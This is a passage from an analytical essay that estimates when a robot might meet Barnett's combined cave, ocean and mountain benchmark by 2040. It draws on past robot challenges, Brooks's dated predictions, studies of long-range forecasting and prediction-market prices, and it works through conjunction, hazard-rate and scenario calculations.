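Four of the challenges with a pass mark have ended. Teams met the first deadline in the Urban Challenge and the Ocean Discovery XPRIZE, and the Grand Challenge took 19 months longer than DARPA had hoped. Nobody won the Lunar XPRIZE, even though the organisers extended the deadline by more than five years. Four cases are far too few for a reliable success rate, and their differences from Barnett's question are a bigger problem than their small number.

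In the 2004 Grand Challenge, the best vehicle covered about 5% of the course. Nineteen months later, Stanford University's Stanley completed a similar course in just under seven hours. As in Beijing, the first race was a poor guide to the second. Repeating an event helps teams improve, because they learn what broke and know when they will get another chance.

The Robotics Challenge is the closest precedent for a combined benchmark. Each robot had to drive a vehicle and get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble or clear debris, climb stairs and complete a surprise task. The winner, South Korea's DRC-HUBO, could walk like a person or kneel and roll on wheels built into its legs. Its success suggests that a body that changes shape can suit varied tasks. But people operated the robots over a deliberately poor radio link, and a human-sized machine could do every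 task on dry land.

RoboCup's goal also combines several abilities, including running, kicking, keeping balance in a tackle and playing as a team. *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (2023) reports a survey of 39 people who had been involved in RoboCup for an average of nine and a half years. They ranked 12 areas of research, first by importance to the 2050 match and then by how hard it would be to reach the necessary level. Few other robot challenges have run for so long, and RoboCup has lasted because it holds yearly tournaments with goals that teams can reach much sooner.

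### Why these challenges flatter Barnett's robot

Sponsors choose goals that they think teams can reach. A company or government agency that pays for a contest wants somebody to succeed, preferably while its current staff still work there, so it consults engineers and drops or softens ideas that look hopeless. The Ocean Discovery XPRIZE was demanding, but the winning team could pair an existing AUV, a Kongsberg HUGIN, with an uncrewed surface vessel. Barnett had no sponsor to satisfy, and nobody checked whether 85% propulsion efficiency was sensible before it went into his list.

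People also remember contests with famous winners better than contests that failed, so any reference class drawn from well-known examples will contain too many successes.

Money and a fixed date are the second source of bias. DARPA offered $2 million for the 2005 race, which 195 teams applied to enter, and spent far more on the Subterranean Challenge. With a fixed date, teams have to finish a working machine, and a public event gives companies such as Honor a reason to enter even if the prize is small. Barnett's question has a deadline but no event, and Manifold's play currency can't fund an expedition to K2. No known prize exists for a robot that can do all three tasks.

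A prize also has to be large enough for the task. First place in the Lunar XPRIZE was worth $20 million, but the Israeli team SpaceIL spent about $100 million on its lander, which crashed into the Moon in 2019, after the contest had closed. In March 2025, more than 12 years after the first deadline, Firefly's Blue Ghost became the first private lander to touch down upright and carry out its full mission. It still would not have won the prize, because it had no rover. Barnett's robot might cost less than a Moon landing, but its developer would have to pay for sea trials, cave expeditions and several Himalayan seasons with no prize to win.

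The longer time before Barnett's deadline, however, favors success. Most of these deadlines were two to five years away when the sponsor announced them, while a team that started work in late 2026 would have 13 years before Barnett's. A feat that misses a three-year deadline can easily happen within ten years. The Grand Challenge, for example, had failed as of March 2004 but succeeded within the next two years.

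Even so, early success at one feat is weak evidence about wider goals that depend on it. In 2000, the US Congress set a target for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, which was partly why the Grand Challenge was held. Teams' driverless vehicles completed the desert course in 2005, ten years before the deadline, but the army came nowhere near the target. It still needed vehicles that worked reliably in many places and a reason to replace thousands of existing ones.

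The same caution applies to running. Honor needed one robot to do one thing on a known course, where a clock measured its progress. If a sponsor offered $50 million for the fastest robot on El Capitan, the climbing record could change just as quickly. Engineers would still have to work out cave mapping and deep-ocean swimming, and combine all three abilities in one machine.

### Brooks's dated predictions

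Rodney Brooks, who doubts that humanoids will soon learn to use their hands well, has made his forecasts unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen no earlier than a given year. For a few, he also gives a year by which he expects it to happen.

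| What the robot can do | Brooks's earliest date |
|---|---|
| Carry a parcel from a vehicle to just inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in real use |
| Find its way around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one |
| Give an elderly person several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing | 2028 |
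| Use dexterous hands that are generally available | 2030, and he hopes by 2040 |
| Seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 |

When Brooks published his scorecard in January 2026, only the first dates for parcels and for homes had arrived, so it is too early to judge most of his robot predictions. Flash's record does not contradict those in the table because none of them is about running, swimming or climbing.

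Brooks's method also favours pessimists. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is wrong only if the feat happens before 2030, so it is equally correct whether the feat happens in 2031 or never. His scorecard is a useful check on people who promise robots within a year or two, but a run of correct predictions would not show that he knows when the robots will arrive.

The prediction about hands is the most relevant to Barnett's question, because its later date almost coincides with his deadline. Barnett's robot needs only one pair of hands, though, and they don't have to be for sale. In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks added a gloomier forecast that robots in actual use will still be far less dexterous than human hands after 2036. If Brooks is right, a climbing team would have to rely on purpose-made grippers or on a laboratory hand much better than anything on sale.

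### Forecasts ten years or more ahead

Little good evidence exists on how accurate such long forecasts are. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, looked for past forecasting exercises that could provide it. Most of the forecasts he found were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. He concluded that they were a poor basis for judging whether people can forecast well ten or more years ahead.

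Some of the best data on forecasting come from politics. Grace and colleagues mention a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues published a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over long periods, but only on some subjects. The study also covered rare, slow-moving events, whereas a robot's half-marathon time can fall by two-thirds in a year.

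Grace and colleagues are more hopeful about forecasting technology, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been fairly regular over long periods. Battery improvements might be predictable too. A trend is harder to find for a robot that has to pass sixteen tests, because nobody has measured how close any machine comes to passing all of them.

Small changes in wording can also move a long-range forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, which is nearly the same question, the even-chance date was 2116. A year earlier, the date for tasks had been 2060.

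The form of the question also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents gave the chance of an event by a fixed year, and the other half gave the year in which the chance would reach a fixed level. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put even odds 34 years away, and the second group's put them 17 years away. Barnett's question fixes the year, so if traders behave like the researchers, they may give his robot a lower chance than they would imply by naming a date. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate.

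The most relevant long-range test may be a 2018 study by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army's research laboratory, in which experts judged how many 1990s forecasts about the military technology of 2020 had come true. Overall accuracy was quite high, which is encouraging for forecasts of 2040. But armies pay for much of the technology that their own experts predict, which, like a funded prize, makes the forecasts more likely to come true.

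Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were considerably more accurate than those about technology with mainly physical effects. On that evidence, it should be easier to predict when a robot will be able to map a cave than when one will be able to hang from a rock face for days or swim at 16.1 km/h for 12 hours.

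## How is a probability or a date worked out?

Traders on Manifold gave Barnett's combined question about the robot a probability of 65% in December 2025. In May 2026 they gave his climbing question, which is part of the combined one, a probability of 69%. A forecaster can check whether these two probabilities are consistent before looking at any robots.

### Do the prices fit together?

Any robot that earns a yes on the combined question should also earn one on the climbing question, so the combined price should never be the higher of the two. *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011) calls this the conjunction rule: two events together are never more probable than either one alone. Barnett's prices obey the rule, but only just:

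chance of passing everything = chance of climbing × chance of everything else, given climbing

0.65 = 0.69 × 0.94

If both prices had applied on the same day, they would imply that a robot able to climb the Eiger, El Capitan and Everest by itself has a 94% chance of meeting all the other requirements by 2040. That looks far too high. Such a robot would have good balance, planning and reliability, which would help it in a cave. But its climbs would not be evidence that it could swim 193 km in 12 hours or survive at a depth of 1,500 m.

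The prices are five months apart, and either could have moved in that time, which explains some of the oddity. A robot could also satisfy the combined question without the two outside validators that the climbing question requires, though this should be rare.

A trader could try to profit from the small gap by buying one share against the combined question for 0.35 mana (Manifold's play currency) and one share in favor of the climbing question for 0.69, a total of 1.04. If a robot passes everything, or if none climbs the mountains, only one share pays 1 mana and she loses 0.04. If a robot climbs the mountains but fails elsewhere, each share pays 1 mana and she gains 0.96. She would expect a profit if she gave that last outcome more than a 4% chance.

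People often misjudge how likely combined events are. In a well-known experiment, participants read a description of a woman called Linda, and most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) suggests that people may average the chances of the parts when they should multiply them. In one experiment, simple averaging accounted for about 49% of the variation in people's answers. Someone who gave a robot a 60% chance of mapping caves, an 80% chance of swimming the deep ocean and a 50% chance of climbing the highest mountains would get a 63% chance of all three by averaging, but only 24% by multiplying.

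Sports betting is a weaker parallel. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that parlays, single bets that win only if several results all happen, are overpriced by more than errors in the individual prices can explain. The paper attributes the excess to a separate markup on parlays. Manifold uses the same pricing formula for a question with sixteen conditions as for any other, so this explanation does not apply there.

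### How much can a small market tell?

The combined question had 29 traders and 1,162 mana of trading in December 2025, and the climbing question had 24 traders and 743 mana in May 2026. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) gives the price of mana during its main experiment on the site as 100 to the dollar. At that rate, the trading in both questions would have been worth about $19.

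Manifold sets prices with a formula based on a pool of yes and no shares. For a market that opens at 50%, the formula is:

price of yes = no shares in the pool / all shares in the pool

When somebody buys YES shares, the pool loses YES shares and gains NO shares in amounts that keep the product of the two totals constant. If a pool starts with 1,000 of each, one trader could move the price from 50% to 65% by spending 363 mana (less than $4) on YES shares.

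Other traders should push a mistaken price back, but they can take a long time. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 Manifold markets with an average of 27 traders, close to the number in Barnett's questions. They randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. After 60 days, other traders had undone only about 41% of the change in markets that were still open. After a week, they had undone 17% in markets with fewer traders than the median and 33% in the rest. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would not resolve by the end of 2025 because these are less typical of other sites, but noted that very long-running markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

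Manifold's general record is much better than this might suggest. Markets are well calibrated if events priced at 65% happen about 65% of the time. According to Manifold's *Calibration*, calibration stops improving once a market has between 10 and 20 traders, and both of Barnett's questions have more than that. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared prices with outcomes in 6,272 markets about events outside the market creators' lives. The final prices overstated the chance of yes by only 0.9 percentage points on average.

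However, those markets had a median life of 33 days, while Barnett's question still has more than 13 years to run. A market's final price can also reflect news that has nearly settled the matter. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people think a possibility is more likely when it is described explicitly, so Barnett's sixteen-part description may raise forecasters' estimates.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* looked at earlier prices and found a larger bias. Prices overstated the chance of yes by about eight points three days after markets opened, and by about six points halfway to their close. For markets that lasted a year, early prices were hardly more informative than the overall share of markets that ended in yes. Among markets tagged as AI, that share was about 32%. These results need caution, because a reader objected that the analysis had selected markets using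 information that was unavailable at the time of the forecasts, and the author accepted the objection and decided to hide the post. New Year's resolutions, most of which failed, also probably account for a good part of the bias.

Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts without a market, may be somewhat more accurate than Manifold. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared the two on 64 questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, but the questions were not a random sample, and Metaculus usually had many more forecasters.

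### Why long-dated prices go uncorrected

A trader who expects to make 0.10 mana on a share will like the bet much less if she has to wait until 2040. Suppose she thinks the combined question has a 10% chance of resolving yes. She can buy a share against it for 0.35 mana and expects to receive 0.90, a return of about 7% a year over 14 years. If she thinks the chance is 50%, the expected return is 2.6% a year. A good trader could probably earn far more by using the same mana in a series of short markets.

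*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains why this tends to pull prices towards 50%. At a price of 0.20, a yes share ties up 0.20 and a no share ties up 0.80. An error of 0.02 in the price therefore offers a much higher percentage return to people buying yes, so more of them are willing to wait, and their bets raise the price. When the price is above 50%, the same effect lowers it.

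The size of this bias is uncertain. Maresca reports that an earlier study of 1,787 real-money markets found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points. In his own simulation, where language models traded on events up to two years away, the bias was only 0.72 points. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give an example from Polymarket, a real-money site. For months, traders could buy a share for about $0.96 that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. The 4-cent discount need not mean that anyone expected him to return, because it could also compensate buyers for locking up their money for most of the year.

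If waiting has pulled Barnett's price towards 50%, traders actually think the chance is above 65%. If his market shares the bias towards yes that appeared in early Manifold prices, the true chance is below 65%. No standard correction exists for both effects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of two real-money sites, found that the necessary adjustment varied with the subject, the time left and the size of trades.

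A few determined traders can also hold a price in place. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* describes long-term markets, often about human extinction from AI, where a handful of rich users have fixed the price at the level they want. There is no evidence that this has happened to Barnett's question, but it would take very little money. The price on his question is best treated as the opinion of a few interested people, and good arguments about the robot itself should easily outweigh it.

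### Turning a probability into a date

Whatever probability a forecaster settles on, she can convert it into a date with a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant:

chance of success within t years = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

For the chance to be 65% after 14 years, the rate must be 7.5% a year. At that rate, the chance reaches 50% after 9.2 years. Counting from December 2025, the median date is early 2035.

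A constant rate is easy to calculate, but it is implausible. It implies that the robot had about a 7% chance of success in 2026, when people still had to carry Pemba up steep slopes, and a 20% chance by the end of 2028. The rate should be close to zero while no machine can do most of the tasks, and higher once climbing robots, batteries and software have improved.

The table keeps the 65% chance by 2040 but changes how the rate develops.

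| Hazard rate | Chance by end of 2028 | Median date | Chance in 2039, if not yet achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20% | Early 2035 | 7% |
| Rises in proportion to time | 5% | Mid-2037 | 13% |
| Rises with the square of time | 1% | Early 2038 | 19% |

A rising rate moves the median two or three years later without changing the chance by 2040. If 2026 passes without success, that chance should fall from 65% to about 62% under a constant rate, but should barely change if the rate rises in proportion to time.

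The rate might also fall eventually. If engineers could easily build the robot by 2036 and nobody had built it by 2039, the most likely explanation would be that nobody wanted it.

If the chance by 2040 is below 50%, the median date falls after 2040 and depends on what the forecaster assumes about later years. For example, if the chance is 25% and the rate kept rising in proportion to time, the median would be in 2047. But if the chance that nobody ever builds such a robot is above 50%, there is no median date.

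### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can avoid relying on the market by dividing success into steps and estimating the chance of each. The inputs below are illustrative and assume ordinary progress. Each is the chance that a step succeeds before 2040, given that all the steps above it do.

| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Some robot can meet the cave requirements | 0.6 | 60% |
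| Some robot can meet the ocean requirements | 0.8 | 48% |
| Some robot can meet the mountain requirements | 0.5 | 24% |
| One machine can meet all three sets | 0.5 | 12% |
| Somebody builds it, tests it and documents the results | 0.4 | 4.8% |
| Barnett judges it a success | 0.9 | 4.3% |

The ocean gets the highest probability of the three domains because AUVs already have the required depth and endurance, and because exploring flooded caves requires solving some of the same problems. The mountains get a lower probability because no robot has climbed a long natural rock face. The probability of building and testing the robot is lower still, since no customer or prize would pay for the sixteen tests.

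To reach the market's 65%, the six inputs would have to average about 93% (0.93 to the sixth power is about 0.65). That is plausible for one or two steps, but much less so for all six. The average of the inputs in the table is 62%, which is close to the market price. This doesn't prove that traders are averaging, because the match would disappear with other inputs, but it shows that someone who did could easily arrive at a similar price.

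The result changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| A large prize raises the chance that somebody builds and tests it to 0.8 | 8.6% |
| Barnett accepts swapped parts, so "one machine" rises to 0.9 | 7.8% |
| Climbing robots improve quickly, so "mountains" rises to 0.9 | 7.8% |
| All three changes together | 28% |
| Every input is lower: 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.3% |
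| Every input is higher: 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95 | 31% |

Treating any one step as certain would not raise the original result above 11%. To justify a much higher figure, a forecaster has to be optimistic about several steps and have a reason to expect them all to go well together.

### Why multiplying can mislead

Multiplying probabilities along a long chain of steps tends to produce a low answer, because few people like to write down 98% for anything uncertain and every extra step lowers the result. A forecaster who gave each of Barnett's sixteen requirements a 90% chance and multiplied them would get 19%, even though she was confident about every one. With 95% for each, she would get 44%, so the answer would depend heavily on a small difference that nobody can judge well.

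People can also forget that one cause may affect several steps. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI makes robots so capable that each of the three domains has a 95% chance of success. In the other, each has a 5% chance. Each domain's average chance is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The correct chance that all three succeed is about 43%, because they usually succeed or fail together.

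The chain can handle this in principle, since each probability is supposed to be estimated as if the earlier steps had succeeded. A robot that had mastered caves would be strong evidence of the better future, so the chance for the ocean should rise from 50% to 90%, and the chance for the mountains to 95%. People rarely adjust their numbers this much.

It is easier to put the common cause into the calculation directly. In an "advanced" scenario, AI systems can design, build and test new robots so cheaply that a small team, or even one enthusiast, could order Barnett's robot and pay for the expeditions. In an "ordinary" scenario, progress continues roughly as the chain assumes. If success is 90% likely in the advanced scenario and 4% likely in the ordinary one:

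chance of success = 0.90 × chance of advanced + 0.04 × chance of ordinary

For the total to match the market price of 65%, the advanced scenario must have about a 71% chance. That estimate is reasonable for someone who strongly expects AI to transform engineering well before 2040, which is the point on which Cotra and Lee disagree. If the advanced scenario had only a 10% chance, the total would be 13%.

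The 90% deserves as much scrutiny as the 71%. If Barnett still has only a 90% chance of accepting a successful robot, every other step in the advanced scenario would have to be certain for the scenario's overall chance to reach 90%. Cheap engineering would make the robot much easier to build, but somebody would still have to want it, arrange the tests and finish them in time. The next table shows the total under less generous assumptions, keeping the chance in the ordinary scenario at 4%.

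| Chance of the advanced scenario | Success there 50% likely | 70% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 17% | 21% |
| 40% | 22% | 30% | 38% |
| 60% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| 80% | 41% | 57% | 73% |

If success is only 50% likely in the advanced scenario, the total can't reach 65% even if that scenario is certain. The 4% for the ordinary scenario hardly matters, because replacing it with zero would raise the required chance of the advanced scenario only from 71% to 72%.

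### What forecasters expect of other robots

Open questions about other robots provide another check. Metaculus asks its users for a date, and several of its questions are about robots with a much clearer market than Barnett's. *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) is about a robot that can change a baby's diaper without help. *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is about robots that can assemble a computer alone, and *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) sets a maximum price of $1,000. The table adds two of Barnett's other questions on Manifold.

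| Robot | Forecast | Forecasters or traders | Site and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds with LEGO as well as a kindergartner | March 2027 | 219 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Builds a computer alone, commercially available | August 2030 | 19 | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| General-purpose manipulator for under $1,000 | July 2032 | 33 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | 53 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
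| Reliable, general household robot | 49% before 2030 | 640 | Manifold, December 2025 |
| Changes diapers safely, on sale to the public | July 2041 | 18 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Four-legged robot faster than a cheetah | 87% before 2035 | 27 | Manifold, July 2025 |
| Barnett's combined benchmark | 65% before 2040 | 29 | Manifold, December 2025 |

The 11-year gap between the computer and the diaper comes partly from differences between the tasks. Computer parts have standard shapes and stay where the robot puts them, while a baby wriggles and a mistake could injure it. But the wording must also explain some of the gap. A company could have a diaper-changing robot working in its laboratory years before it was willing to sell one to parents, and only the sale would count. The $1,000 limit has a similar effect, since it turns a question about ability into one about manufacturing costs.

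Barnett's household question is more lenient about sales. One trader pointed out that it sets no maximum price and doesn't require the robot to be on general sale. Another replied that it requires satisfied users, which implies that people can at least lease the robot. If a single expensive machine is enough, the event could happen years earlier than if the robot had to be on general sale.

Metaculus users seem more cautious than Manifold traders about household robots. Their forecast is August 2032, with a range of April 2029 to June 2038. If that range covers the middle half of the probability, as is usual on the site, it implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030, compared with 49% on Manifold. Noise or differences in the detailed criteria could explain part of the gap. Manifold's price was unstable even with 640 traders and 540,000 mana of trading, and one trader noticed that it had risen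 from 40% to 60% within months. Another trader wanted to bet more but had run out of mana.

The same range implies a little over a 75% chance that a general household robot will exist by 2040. That is only slightly above the 65% for the combined benchmark, although many companies are trying to build household robots and nobody is known to be building Barnett's. Metaculus users give slightly less than even odds that anyone will be selling a diaper-changing robot by then. That comparison is less direct because the diaper-changing robot has to be on public sale, but it is still hard to see why the combined benchmark should be more likely to be met.

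The 87% price on the cheetah question also looks high. Assuming a constant hazard rate, it implies a median date in late 2028. The fastest humanoid over 100 m averaged about 41 km/h in August 2026, while Barnett asks for 100 km/h on four legs over 500 m of natural ground. His wording makes this slightly easier, because the terrain needs only two difficult features from a list that includes a downhill slope of at least 10 degrees and a soft surface such as dirt. A run down a long dirt slope might therefore meet Manifold's criteria.

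Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap between 87% and 65%, even though the cheetah question allows five years less. A cheetah robot needs one ability and one body, and at the required speed its test would last 18 seconds. If it fell, its developers could repair it and try again the same week.
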